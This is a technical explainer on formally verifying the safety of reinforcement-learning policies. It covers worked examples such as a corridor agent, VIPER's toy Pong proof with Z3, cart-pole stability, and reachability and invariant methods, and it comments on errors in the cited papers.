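Dynamics are *piecewise linear* if the state space divides into finitely many regions with a linear formula in each. ReLU networks are piecewise linear too, so the closed loop is as well, and the next section works through an example. The exact answer is limited to a fixed number of steps because the problem is *undecidable* with unlimited time, as Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues prove for ReLU agents in such environments in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*. No program can determine in every case whether the agent will ever reach a given set of states.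 With a limit on the number of steps, the problem is decidable, but all known methods take at least exponential time in the worst case. Some systems, such as the corridor, still have an easy proof for unlimited time.

The sum-of-squares method relies on the fact that a sum of squares is never negative. For instance, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1, so it is positive for every x. A verifier can search for such a rewriting to prove that an inequality holds for all states at once. The search can fail even when the inequality is true, so failure does not show that the inequality is false.

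For formulas with sines or square roots, a verifier can enclose the true values between simpler upper and lower bounds, as the section on nonlinear dynamics explains. Akinwande and colleagues write that the best current tools still cannot handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems. These methods need a formula, but having one does not guarantee an answer.

If nobody has a formula for the environment, one can fit a neural network to recordings of it. The fitted network is an analytic model, because a verifier can calculate bounds for the learned dynamics just as it does for the policy. However, the proof applies to the fitted network, which may differ from the real environment. If the recordings from the corridor contain no move from the slick patch, the network will probably predict an ordinary step there, and the proof will rely on that wrong prediction.

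### A model may allow more than the environment does

A model does not have to be exact to support a proof. It is enough that it includes every next state that can really occur, even if it includes others as well. The corridor shows how this works. Add a push d to each step, caused for example by an uneven floor:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + aₜ + dₜ, with −w ≤ dₜ ≤ w.

The push can take any value in this range at every step. The set [0, 9) is no longer an inductive invariant, since a push can carry the agent from 7.9 to a position above 9. The larger set [0, 10) is a better candidate.

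- If x is at least 0 and below 8, the agent moves forward, and its next position is at least 1 − w and below 9 + w.
- If x is at least 8 and below 10, the agent moves back, and its next position is at least 7 − w and below 9 + w.

If w is at most 1, both ranges lie within [0, 10), so the agent never reaches the wall. If w is larger than 1, the agent can fail when it starts just below 8. With w = 1.2, for example, a forward move and the strongest push take it from 7.9 to 10.1.

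One proof with w = 1 covers many corridors. It applies if each move carries the agent 2 units, if moves become shorter as a battery runs down, or if the floor changes every day, because none of these changes a move by more than 1 unit. It does not apply to the corridor with 3-unit moves, which would need pushes of 2 units, or to the slick patch, which would need a push of 6. If sensor errors can make the agent misread its position by up to e, it can move forward from anywhere below 8 + e, so the policy is safe exactly when e + w is at most 1.

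The same idea makes approximate formulas usable. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) verifies a controller for an inverted pendulum, a rod that has to stay upright on a pivot. The proof has to show that a rod starting within 20 degrees of upright never tips by 90 degrees. The paper replaces the non-polynomial functions in the physics with *Taylor expansions*, polynomials that are very accurate near a chosen point. If η is the rod's angle from upright in radians, η − η³/6 approximates sin η with an error below 0.08 for angles up to 90 degrees. A model that adds a disturbance of up to 0.08 to this polynomial therefore includes the true sine. Without such a margin, the proof applies to the polynomial model and may not hold for the pendulum.

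A generous model may produce *spurious* counterexamples, meaning ones that cannot happen in the real environment. Suppose the floor pushes as hard as 1.2, but only at positions below 5, and someone sets w to 1.2 for every position. The model then contains the failure from 7.9, although the real agent never fails. A proof would require narrowing the model by letting the bound depend on position.

Models of this kind are *non-deterministic*. They specify which next states are possible but not how likely each one is. A separate section covers stochastic models, which add these probabilities and raise different questions.

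### Partial models

In the corridor, the bound w limits every step, but a useful proof sometimes needs far less information. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, verified Aurora, an agent that decides how fast a computer should send data over the Internet. Sending too fast congests the network and loses data, while sending too slowly wastes capacity. Nobody has a formula for how the Internet will respond, because the response depends on everyone else's traffic.

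Aurora's network receives 30 numbers, three measurements for each of its last ten decisions. They describe delays and how much faster data leaves the sender than it arrives. In the model that Amir and colleagues built with their tool, whiRL 2.0, the state consists of these 30 numbers and the network's output. At each step, the oldest three numbers drop out, the other 27 shift by one place, and three new ones come in. The new numbers can take any values within basic limits, such as that the ratio of current to minimum delay cannot be below 1. Any state can be a starting state, because a controller of this kind should recover from any situation.

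This was enough to prove two liveness properties. If network conditions stay excellent, Aurora eventually sends faster, and if they stay poor, it eventually slows down. The proofs use a version of *k-induction*. The verifier looks for k consecutive states, starting from any state, in which the agent never responds as it should. If no such sequence exists, the agent must eventually respond correctly. For excellent conditions, k = 2 was enough and the proof took a few seconds. For poor conditions, the proof needed k = 5 and took about four and a half hours.

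Both results hold for every network whose conditions stay within the stated range, because the proofs assume nothing else about how the Internet behaves. But the model doesn't include how the sending rate affects later measurements, so it cannot be used to prove that Aurora prevents congestion. It also cannot be used to determine whether a counterexample would occur on a real connection. For example, an earlier version of the tool found inputs that describe excellent conditions but make Aurora slow down immediately. Aurora certainly responds this way to those inputs, but a real connection might never produce them.

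Amir and colleagues loosen the model further by letting a user mark some inputs as irrelevant, which whiRL 2.0 then allows to take any value. If the proof still succeeds, it also holds for the original system. If the tool finds a spurious counterexample, it goes back to the full query.

### Can a verifier use the simulator's source code?

A simulator's source code is itself a formal description of the dynamics, so in principle a simulable model can also be analytic. The code fixes the next state for every state and action using arithmetic and comparisons, much like a formula. A technique called *symbolic execution* can turn some simulators into analytic models.

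Ghaffari (2024), in *Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short example with a position p, a velocity v and an action a. The code adds a + cos(3p) to v and then adds the new v to p. The reward is 100 if p is now exactly 0.5, and −1 otherwise. Symbolic execution runs this code with the letters P, V and A in place of numbers, so the new position comes out as

P + V + A + cos(3P).

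When the code checks whether this expression equals 0.5, the answer could be yes or no. Symbolic execution follows both branches and records the condition for each. It produces a list of cases, each with a condition and formulas for the outcome, which together describe the step for all inputs. Applied to a program for the original corridor, it would produce the two cases of the hand proof. If the code draws a random number, symbolic execution introduces a new letter for the unknown result.

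Loops are a serious obstacle because each possible number of repetitions is a separate case, so a loop that repeats until some condition holds may produce an endless list of cases. Ghaffari describes the usual remedy, which is to stop after a set time or a set number of repetitions or statements. The resulting list is incomplete and can't support a safety proof, because the failure might be in one of the missing cases. Ghaffari instead uses the technique to divide up the state space for training and to choose varied starting states, where a missing case makes training less efficient but does not invalidate a claim.

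Even without loops, the number of cases can become unmanageable. Thirty independent comparisons in a single step produce 2³⁰ cases, about a billion, and every further step multiplies that number. The formulas also remain as difficult as the code that produced them. In Ghaffari's example, the formula still contains the cosine, so a verifier would need enclosures to handle it.

All of this applies to the Atari emulator. The most popular symbolic execution tools work on compiled programs, so machine code is not an obstacle in itself. But a proof that a Pong policy never loses has to cover the ball's path across the screen and back, which takes many frames with many instructions each. The resulting formulas would describe bytes of memory, and someone would still have to relate those bytes to the positions and speeds that the policy uses. Nothing rules this out in principle, but Bastani and colleagues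 instead wrote a simplified game of Pong whose rules fit into a few linear formulas.

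## How a toy version of Pong was verified exactly

Bastani and colleagues' simplified game is a *toy environment*, a small environment with simple, fully known dynamics that make exact verification possible. It has one player, whose paddle slides along the bottom of the screen, and a wall at the top in place of an opponent. The ball bounces off the top, the sides and the paddle without losing speed, and the game ends if the paddle misses the ball at the bottom. The agent has to keep the ball in play for as long as possible.

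### The game in numbers

Five numbers make up the state: the ball's position (x, y), its velocity (vx, vy) and the position p of the paddle's centre. At each step the agent chooses left, right or stay. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high. The ball's vertical speed is between 1 and 2 units per step, its horizontal speed is at most 2, and the paddle extends 4 units to either side of its centre. The unsafe states are therefore those with

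y = 0 and (x ≤ p − 4 or x ≥ p + 4).

As long as the ball hits nothing, one step of such a game is

x′ = x + vx,  y′ = y + vy,  p′ = p + c·a,

where a is −1, 0 or 1 and c is the distance that the paddle moves in one step. At the right-hand wall, the first formula becomes x′ = 60 − (x + vx), and vx changes sign. For example, a ball at 29 with vx = 2 would reach 31, so the bounce puts it back at 29.

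Bastani and colleagues do not give the value of c, but if the paddle may start anywhere, c must be at least about 5 for any policy to be safe. A ball that starts at height 10 with vertical speed 2 lands after five steps. If it falls along the left edge and the paddle starts at the right edge, the paddle has to cover more than 26 units in those five steps.

### Distilling the network into a tree

The team first trained a neural network with 600 neurons to play the game. In testing, it achieved a perfect score by keeping the ball in play for all 250 steps of every game. They then used their algorithm VIPER (Verifiability via Iterative Policy ExtRaction) to turn the network into a decision tree that plays nearly the same way and is much easier to analyse.

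The obvious way to do this is to record the network's games and fit a tree to the recorded states and actions. However, the tree will make small mistakes, and these can lead to states that the network never visited and for which the tree has no training data. An older method, DAGGER, solves this by letting the tree play and recording what the network would have done in the states that the tree reaches. VIPER does the same but gives some states more weight than others:

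1. Play several games with the current policy, which in the first round is the network itself.
2. Add every visited state to the records, together with the network's action in that state.
3. Draw a training set from the records, choosing states in proportion to their weight.
4. Fit a new tree to the training set and return to step 1.

After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER returns the best of the trees. The weight of a state s is

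V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total reward that the network can expect from s, and Q(s, a) is the total if it first takes action a. The difference is the cost of the worst possible action. When the ball is high above the paddle, a wrong move costs little. When the ball is about to land near the end of the paddle, a wrong move loses the game, so the tree should get these states right first. The training method used for toy Pong does not produce Q, so VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to each action instead.

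Bastani and colleagues use a small example to show why it isn't enough to count how often the tree agrees with the network. In a long row of states, the best policy walks left and steps down just before the end, for a reward of T. A policy that always goes left differs from the best one in a single state, but it earns nothing because it misses the step down. A policy that always goes right reaches the other end and earns slightly less than T, even though it differs from the best policy in almost every state. Weighting states by how much a wrong action would reduce the reward is probably also why VIPER's tree for Atari Pong was about a tenth the size of DAGGER's.

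None of this guarantees that the tree is safe, so it needs its own safety proof. The team proved a limit on how much reward a closely related algorithm can lose, but that proof does not apply to decision trees, and it concerns average reward in any case.

### Why tree and game together are piecewise linear

The tree for toy Pong has 31 nodes, of which 15 are comparisons such as "is p below 12.5?" and 16 are leaves. The leaves divide the state space into 16 boxes, with one fixed action in each. The game's rules also divide the state space into regions, according to whether the ball is about to hit a wall, the paddle or nothing. Wherever a box and a region overlap, a single linear formula gives the next state.

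Advancing time in whole steps helps keep the formula for the ball's position linear. After three steps of free flight, the ball is at x + 3vx, where x and vx are the unknowns. If the flight time were also unknown, the formula would contain the product of vx and that time, so it would no longer be linear.

### From an endless game to 40 steps

The safety property has no time limit, but a solver can only handle a fixed number of steps. Bastani and colleagues bridge this gap with the set Y₀ of all states in which the ball is in the upper half of the screen. They set out to prove that a ball starting in Y₀ is back in Y₀ after at most

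⌈2 · 20 / 1⌉ = 40 steps,

which is the time that the slowest ball needs to cross the full height of the screen twice. The limit is generous. A falling ball reaches the bottom within 20 steps, and if the paddle returns it, it needs at most 10 more to reach the upper half. A limit that was too short would produce false alarms for slow balls, whereas one that is too long only gives the solver more work.

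Such a result covers the whole game. A missed ball ends the game, so if the ball returns to the upper half, the agent cannot have lost in the meantime. The ball is then in Y₀ again, and its speed is still within the limits because bounces change only its direction. The same result therefore applies to the next 40 steps, and so on indefinitely. Y₀ together with all the states the ball passes through on its way back is an inductive invariant, though Y₀ alone is not, because the ball keeps leaving it.

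The team also simplified the query. A rising ball in the upper half will bounce off the top and come down, so it is enough to consider balls that start by falling. Since only the paddle can turn a falling ball around, it is enough to show that the ball moves upwards at some point within the 40 steps.

### The formula and its misprint

Z3 is a general-purpose solver. Given a formula built from linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not", it searches for values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. To use it, Bastani and colleagues describe 40 steps of play in one formula. The unknowns are the states s₀ to s₄₀, with five numbers each, or 205 numbers in total. Let S₁, …, Sₖ be the regions of the state space, and let fᵢ be the linear formula that applies in Sᵢ. The constraint for step t is

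φₜ = ⋀ᵢ (sₜ₋₁ ∈ Sᵢ ⇒ sₜ = fᵢ(sₜ₋₁)).

The symbol ⋀ᵢ means "and" over all regions, so whichever region the state is in, the next state has to follow that region's formula. If ψₜ stands for "sₜ is in Y₀", the claim to prove, without the two simplifications, is

(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φ₄₀ ∧ ψ₀) ⇒ (ψ₁ ∨ … ∨ ψ₄₀).

Z3 receives the negation of this claim:

φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φ₄₀ ∧ ψ₀ ∧ ¬ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬ψ₄₀.

A solution is a counterexample, a trajectory that starts in the upper half and does not return in time. If there is no solution, the claim holds for every start. Given enough time, existing methods can always decide whether a linear formula over real numbers has a solution, so the verification is exact.

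In both the preprint and the conference proceedings, Bastani and colleagues print φₜ with "or" between the regions instead of "and". Read literally, that constraint is always true. In the corridor, for example, it would be

(x < 8 ⇒ x′ = x + 1) or (x ≥ 8 ⇒ x′ = x − 1).

With x = 5 and x′ = 100, the second half is true because 5 is less than 8, so the whole constraint allows a jump from 5 to 100. A solver using it could return arbitrary trajectories and would find a "counterexample" for every policy. The team obtained proofs, so their program cannot have used the constraint as printed. An "or" would be correct if each part read "sₜ₋₁ is in Sᵢ *and* sₜ = fᵢ(sₜ₋₁)", which matches the paper's description of φₜ elsewhere.

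### A counterexample and two repairs

The 31-node tree also played perfectly in tests, but Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. A poster by Bastani and colleagues places the failure on the right side.

For example, with invented numbers, suppose the ball falls straight down at x = 28, the paddle moves 6 units per step, and the tree moves it right when its centre is below 26 and left otherwise. The paddle's centre can then alternate between 23.7 and 29.7. The paddle catches the ball if the ball lands when the centre is at 29.7, 1.7 units away, but misses it if the centre is at 23.7, 4.3 units away.

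The team examined the real counterexample by hand and found two ways to remove it. The first was to add a node at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in a part of the state space where the tree had taken a clearly poor one. The second was to leave the tree alone and make the paddle one unit longer, so that it extends 4.5 units to either side. After each change, Z3 proved that no counterexamples remained. Every run took just under five seconds. Lengthening the paddle changes the environment, which is easy for a game's designer to do, but the resulting proof does not apply to the same tree with the old paddle.

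The original network did not have this counterexample, so distillation introduced the fault. That does not make the network safer than the repaired tree, because Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it had other counterexamples. Verifying the network with the same kind of formula would require a copy of it for each step. Over 40 steps, the copies would contain 24,000 neurons, compared with 640 leaves for the tree. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) identifies these repeated copies as a reason such queries can become intractable. The guarantee covers only the repaired tree, so anyone relying on it has to use the tree in place of the network.

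### The simplifications that made this possible

Each simplification in toy Pong removes a particular obstacle to an exact proof.

| Simplification | Obstacle it removes |
|---|---|
| Rules written as formulas | An emulator that can only be run |
| A wall instead of an opponent | Disturbances from a player outside the agent's control |
| Straight flight and flat walls | Nonlinear dynamics |
| Constant speed, with a vertical speed of at least 1 | Rallies of unlimited length |
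| Exact positions and velocities as input | Camera images |
| A tree with 31 nodes | Too many cases at each step |

The proof depends on a lower limit on vertical speed, which is easy to overlook. A ball with a vertical speed of 0.001 takes up to 20,000 steps to fall, and a formula for 40 steps doesn't cover that. Friction would cause the same problem. Multiplying the speed by 0.99 at every step is still a linear rule, but the ball would eventually be slower than the proof assumes.

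In practice, having written rules for the environment matters most. *viper verifiable reinforcement learning*, an independent reimplementation, covers only a toy version of Pong because that game's dynamics are easy to write as a formula.

### Checking every state of a finite environment

If a toy environment has finitely many states, a verifier needs no solver, because it can search every state the agent can reach. Suppose a 5-by-5 grid has a pit at column 3, row 3. The policy moves right until it reaches the last column, then up until it reaches the top, and then stays there. If the agent may start anywhere in row 1, the bottom row, the search visits the five squares of that row and the other four of the last column, then finds no new squares. None of these nine squares is the pit, so the agent never falls in, however long it runs. If the agent may also start at column 1 of row 3, the search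 reaches the pit in two moves and returns that path as a counterexample.

Each guard that wanders around the grid multiplies the number of states by 25. Restricting all of toy Pong's quantities to whole numbers, or to tenths, makes it finite too.

| Environment | Number of states |
|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid, agent alone | 25 |
| 5 × 5 grid with one guard | 625 |
| 5 × 5 grid with three guards | 390,625 |
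| Toy Pong in whole numbers | 403,620 |
| Toy Pong in tenths | about 16 billion |

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) reports how long it took to check trained policies in small games. The check took 2.5 seconds for a Freeway policy that reached 123 states, and 146 seconds for a Crazy Climber policy that reached 8,192. At the Crazy Climber rate of about 18 milliseconds per state, checking toy Pong would take two hours if its state were recorded in whole numbers and about nine years if it were recorded in tenths. Almost all the time goes into building the list of states and transitions. When no policy was involved, a program listed and checked all 40,960 states of Crazy Climber in 0.4 seconds, so the slow part is presumably running the network in every state.

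Fixing the policy also shrinks the search, which then follows only the actions that the policy takes. *COOL-MC* (2022), a tool for checking trained policies, made one environment small enough to check in this way, though it still had a million states and more than 29 million transitions. On Frozen Lake, a small grid of slippery ice, the tool analyzed a network trained for 100,000 episodes and separated the squares from which the agent can never fall into the water from those where it still can.

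Checking toy Pong on a grid of positions, however fine, does not verify the original game, because the ball can be between grid points. A proof for positions in tenths, for example, does not cover a ball at 28.35. Bastani and colleagues therefore ruled out enumeration and used a formula over real numbers.

### Do results about toys matter?

A critic can object that toy Pong was built to avoid everything that makes verification hard. Real tasks have nonlinear dynamics, disturbances and many more than five state variables, so verifying toy Pong is no evidence that anyone can overcome these difficulties. The survey by Marzari and colleagues supports this. They call scalability the dominant bottleneck for multi-step verification and note that most methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, while real systems face disturbances, change over time and differ from their models.

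Toy Pong shows that a policy with a perfect test record can still have a losing start, and that verification can find it. One example is enough to show this, even in a toy game. If it happens with five variables and no randomness, there is no reason to trust a clean test record more in a complicated environment. However, verifying a 31-node tree in five seconds does not help anyone estimate how long verification would take for a walking robot.

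People can also find the right answer for a toy problem by other means, which lets them check the verifier itself. In *VESPA*, the verifier could not confirm that six high-scoring cart-pole policies were safe, including a tree made with VIPER. Simulating that tree from 100 million starts, more runs than anyone could do on a physical robot, turned up 12 real failures, so the verdict was not a false alarm. A test of 1,000 episodes would have had about one chance in 8,000 of finding any.

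### What later work kept and dropped

Zhu and colleagues also used a trained network to guide the search for a simpler policy, but their policy was a short program instead of a tree. VIPER looks for a tree that plays well and verifies it afterwards, whereas their method searches only for programs that meet the safety constraints and uses counterexamples to direct the search.

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) keeps the neural network and makes the state space finite instead. It divides the state space into boxes and gives the network the box that contains the current state, not the exact state, so the network takes the same action throughout each box. A verifier can then treat the boxes as a finite environment. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the method splits the boxes involved, trains the network again and repeats the check. The team used this method on six standard control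 tasks.

VESPA also uses trees, but trains them directly instead of having them imitate a network, and it automates the repair that Bastani and colleagues did by hand. It traces each counterexample back to earlier states and starts half of the new training episodes there. In one test, a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. None of the 12 original trees reached the goal within 200 steps from every start. After at most five rounds of repair, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree that provably reached it from every start within that limit. With the same amount of training from ordinary starts, 46 of 60 runs succeeded. Much of the improvement therefore came from the extra training, and the counterexamples added to it.

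VESPA uses over-approximation instead of exact verification so that it can handle longer runs and nonlinear dynamics. This caused few false alarms in the car task, where 98.6 percent of the starting regions without a safety proof contained a real failure. Like the method of Bastani and colleagues, VESPA and the method of Jin and colleagues require the dynamics to be known in advance.

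## Nonlinear dynamics and unlimited time

In toy Pong, the ball moves in straight lines and keeps returning to the upper half of the screen, so a formula for 40 steps could cover an endless game exactly. In cart-pole, by contrast, the pull of gravity on the pole depends on the sine of its angle, which is not piecewise linear, and there is no obvious point where the game starts over. Bastani and colleagues also verified cart-pole policies, but only for approximations of the game.

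### Two proofs about cart-pole

In the cart-pole task, the state is the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular velocity. In one version, the agent has to move the cart to the right without letting the pole tip too far, and each action pushes the cart left or right with fixed force. A decision tree with a single comparison earned the maximum reward.

For the safety proof, the team replaced the dynamics with a linear formula, As + Ba, where A and B are fixed matrices, and limited the horizon to ten steps. The formula is accurate while the pole is nearly upright. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up for those ten steps from every start in which all four variables are between −0.05 and 0.05. Strictly speaking, the proof applies only to the formula, because it includes no margin for the difference between the formula and the true dynamics.

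In another version, the cart doesn't have to go anywhere, and the team tried to prove *stability*, which means that the system settles at its target state, here upright and at rest. The tree again earned a perfect reward, but neither the tree nor the network it imitated was stable. The reward only requires the pole to stay above a certain height, so a policy can let the pole sway forever and still earn a perfect reward.

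The team therefore trained a new tree to imitate a classical controller, which calculates its pushes from a model of the dynamics and is stable at least for the linear approximation. The new tree has a linear formula in each leaf, so it can push gently when the pole is almost upright. The stability proof replaced the dynamics with a Taylor polynomial of degree 5 and took 3.9 seconds. It covers every starting state in which all four variables are within 0.03 of zero. These states form a box with about 13 percent of the volume of the box in the safety proof.

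Bastani and colleagues suggest that finding an invariant and using upper and lower bounds on the dynamics could avoid their approximations, and later methods have done both.

### Reachability analysis step by step

Suppose a verifier has formulas for the dynamics but cannot calculate the reachable set exactly. It can calculate an over-approximation at each step instead:

1. Enclose the starting states in a simple set, such as a box.
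2. Calculate bounds on the actions that the policy can take in this set.
3. Use the bounds on states and actions to calculate bounds on the next state, and enclose all possible next states in a new simple set.
4. Stop without a verdict if the new set overlaps the unsafe states. Otherwise return to step 2, until the horizon.

If the verifier gets to the horizon without finding an overlap, the agent is safe up to that point.

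Bound propagation handles step 2 for a neural network. Step 3 needs an *enclosure* of each nonlinear formula, meaning a lower and an upper bound that are easier to calculate with. For angles θ between 0 and 1 radian, for example,

0.84θ ≤ sin θ ≤ 0.84θ + 0.061.

The verifier can replace sin θ with any value between these two straight lines. It loses some precision but never misses a possible next state. If it treats the angles below and above 0.5 separately, it can use tighter lines for each half, and the gap shrinks from 0.061 to about 0.008 below 0.5 and 0.021 above it.

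If the agent's surroundings move continuously between decisions, the verifier also has to enclose the motion during each time step. Several tools do this with *Taylor models*, each of which consists of a polynomial and an interval guaranteed to contain the polynomial's error.

### Why the bounds grow

Even without any nonlinearity, the calculated sets can grow when the true ones shrink. Consider a system with a single number x, where the policy chooses u = −0.5x and the next state is

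x′ = x + u.

The policy halves x at every step, so a system that starts in [−1, 1] moves steadily towards 0. A verifier that follows the steps above finds that u is between −0.5 and 0.5. If it then adds the ranges of x and u, it gets [−1.5, 1.5] for x′. This range allows for x = 1 together with u = 0.5, although the policy chooses u = −0.5 when x = 1. This mistake multiplies the width of the range by 1.5 at each step.

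| Step | True half-width | Calculated half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 3.38 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 5.06 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 7.59 |

After five steps, the calculated range is 243 times too wide. If the unsafe states begin at x = 2, the verifier can no longer prove the system safe after two steps, even though x never goes beyond 1.

Enclosing each set in a simple shape causes a further loss of precision, called the *wrapping effect*. Suppose the state is a point in the plane and each step rotates it by 45 degrees around the origin. If the starting set is an upright square, the upright box that contains it after one step must be √2 times as wide. Each later step rotates the previous box, so the new box must be wider by the same factor. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide.

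### Three ways to keep the bounds tight

One remedy is to split the starting set and follow each piece separately. If the verifier cuts [−1, 1] into 100 equal pieces, the calculated half-width after five steps falls from 7.59 to about 0.11. Each further step needs 1.5 times as many pieces to keep each piece's calculated width the same. The number of pieces grows even faster with the number of state variables, since cutting each of four variables into 100 parts gives 100 million boxes.

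A second remedy is to analyse the policy and the dynamics together. If the verifier records that u = −0.5x instead of just the range of u, it can simplify x + u to 0.5x and gets the exact answer. For a neural network, it usually has to settle for two lines, such as

−0.5x − 0.1 ≤ u ≤ −0.5x + 0.1.

The next state is then between 0.5x − 0.1 and 0.5x + 0.1. The calculated half-width is 0.225 after five steps and never exceeds 1. The policy now counteracts the verifier's errors the same way it counteracts a disturbance.

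The third remedy is to keep such relationships across several steps. In the rotation example, a verifier can express the state after eight steps as a formula in the starting state. The eight turns add up to a full circle, so the formula gives the original square. With nonlinear dynamics, the formulas carry error terms that accumulate, and longer formulas take more time to evaluate. A verifier therefore needs a limit on how much of this information it keeps.

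### Functions that cover unlimited time

Reachability analysis covers only the steps it has calculated, unless a set it calculates lies inside the ones before it. An inductive invariant covers all time with a check of a single step. For the corridor, an interval was enough, but many systems need an invariant with a curved boundary. One way to describe such a boundary is with a *barrier function* B, which assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

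1. B(s) ≥ 0 for every starting state s;
2. B(s) < 0 for every unsafe state s;
3. if B(s) ≥ 0, then B(f(s, π(s))) ≥ 0 as well.

The states with B(s) ≥ 0 then form an inductive invariant. In continuous time, the third condition holds if B never decreases along a trajectory.

For example, take a car at distance d from a wall, travelling towards it at speed v, with a policy that brakes at a constant rate b until the car stops. The unsafe states are those with d < 0, and a suitable barrier function is

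B(d, v) = d − v²/(2b).

The second term is the braking distance. While the car brakes, d and the braking distance both fall at rate v, so B stays constant. A car that starts with B ≥ 0 therefore never hits the wall. No box of distances and speeds could replace B, because in any box that includes moving cars, a moving car at the smallest distance would leave the box immediately.

A *Lyapunov function* V proves stability instead. It measures how far the state is from its target, which by convention is 0, and in a region around the target it must satisfy

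- V(0) = 0;
- V(s) > 0 for every other state s;
- V decreases along every trajectory, except at 0 itself.

For dynamics ds/dt = f(s), where f includes the policy, the rate of change of V is ∇V(s) · f(s), so the last condition requires ∇V(s) · f(s) to be negative. If the set of states with V(s) ≤ ρ is bounded and lies inside the region, no trajectory can leave it, because V would have to rise for that to happen. If the set also contains no unsafe states, V proves safety as well.

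The region matters because a nonlinear system can be stable near its target and unstable further away. For example, if dx/dt = −x + x³ and V(x) = x², the rate of change of V is −2x²(1 − x²), which is negative only for x between −1 and 1, apart from 0. From 1.1, the system moves away from 0 and never comes back. The linear approximation dx/dt = −x leaves out the cubic term and is stable from every start, so a proof of that stability would not hold for the original system.

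For cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues used V(s) = sᵀPs, a quadratic function with a matrix P that they calculated from the linear approximation. They then searched for the largest ρ for which some matrix Λ satisfies, at every state s,

(sᵀΛs)(sᵀP f(s)) + (ρ − sᵀPs)‖s‖² ≤ 0 and sᵀΛs ≥ 0.

If V(s) is below ρ and s is not 0, the second term is positive, so the first must be negative. Since sᵀΛs is not negative, sᵀP f(s), which is half the rate of change of V, must be negative. Sum-of-squares programming can search for ρ and Λ because f is a polynomial here, and it found ρ = 3.75. For comparison, the team ran a method that checks the state space piece by piece. After more than ten minutes, it had verified a region with 10⁻¹⁵ of the volume.

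This argument uses only the linear formula from the leaf of the tree that contains the target. It is complete if every state with V(s) ≤ ρ belongs to that leaf. The paper instead uses only the states with V(s) ≤ ρ that belong to the leaf. In general that isn't enough, because a trajectory could cross into another leaf, where the policy acts differently, while V is still falling.

Checking these functions is usually much easier than finding them. A person, an optimisation program or a neural network can propose a candidate, and the proof is equally good if a sound verifier confirms that the candidate meets the conditions. The next section covers versions of these functions for random environments.

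### Finding an invariant automatically

Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, extend reachability analysis to unlimited time. Their program calculates sets X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on, each of which contains everything reachable in one step from the one before. It stops with a proof when, for some k,

Xₖ ⊆ X₀ ∪ … ∪ Xₖ₋₁

and none of the sets contains an unsafe state. From then on nothing new can appear, so the union is an inductive invariant. If a set overlaps the unsafe states, the answer is inconclusive, and the program may also run forever.

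The shape of the sets determines whether this works. Bacci and colleagues use *template polyhedra*, shapes with flat sides whose directions the user chooses in advance. For each direction, an optimisation program finds how far the next states can extend. The program includes both the dynamics and the network's ReLUs, so it preserves the relationship between state and action within each step. For nonlinear formulas, it divides the possible inputs into small intervals and looks up a range that contains the outputs for each.

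The cruise-control example shows how the choice of template matters. The agent's car follows another car that drives at a constant speed, and the two must not collide. With boxes, the program records a range for each car's position but not the distance between them, so it soon cannot rule out a collision. Octagons also record the distance, which avoids this false alarm. But they still record each car's position along the road, which keeps increasing, so every new set contains states that the earlier sets did not. The successful template records only the distance, the difference in speed and the agent's acceleration, and leaves out the cars' positions on the road.

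The team tested neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, most of them with two layers of 64 ReLUs, and allowed 300 seconds for each proof.

| System | State variables | Agents proved safe | Average steps until nothing new | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball (boxes) | 2 | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 s |
| Cruise control | 6 | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s |
| Cruise control with sensor errors | 6 | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s |
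| Cart-pole, 0.001 s steps | 4 | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.02 s steps | 4 | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s |

The paper takes the drop from 20 to 5 to mean that few agents remain safe with sensor errors. The drop may also reflect the time limit or the looser bounds, since the method can't prove that an agent is unsafe. For cart-pole, boxes and octagons over all the variables failed for every agent, and the successful template leaves out the cart's position. The proofs therefore show that the pole never tips by more than 12 degrees, but not that the cart stays on its track.

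The printed cruise-control numbers are also inconsistent. The agent may start 30 metres behind the other car, driving 8 m/s faster, and can brake at up to 1 m/s². The gap would shrink by 32 metres before the agent matched the other car's speed, so no policy could avoid a collision from there. Unless the verifier is unsound, at least one of these numbers must differ from the one used in the experiments.

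Bacci and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, in which they analysed the network on its own to find the range of observations that can lead to each action, then combined these ranges with the dynamics. It failed for every agent, either because the bounds were too loose or it ran out of time.

### What no verifier can do

None of these methods always produces an answer, and for unlimited time no method can. The result mentioned earlier, which Akintunde and colleagues proved for ReLU agents, is based on a general fact about piecewise-linear systems. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every such system, starting state and unsafe set defined by linear inequalities, whether the trajectory ever enters the unsafe set.

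The reason is that a piecewise-linear system can imitate a computer program. Consider a program that uses two counters, c and d, and has lines such as

- line 4: add 1 to c and go to line 5;
- line 5: if d is 0, go to line 8; otherwise subtract 1 from d and go to line 4.

The state consists of the line number, c and d. Each line changes these three numbers by a linear formula with at most two cases, so the program is a piecewise-linear system. Programs of this kind can carry out any calculation that a computer can, and by a classic theorem, no algorithm can determine, for every such program, whether it ever reaches its last line. Therefore no verifier can determine, for every such system, whether it reaches that line.

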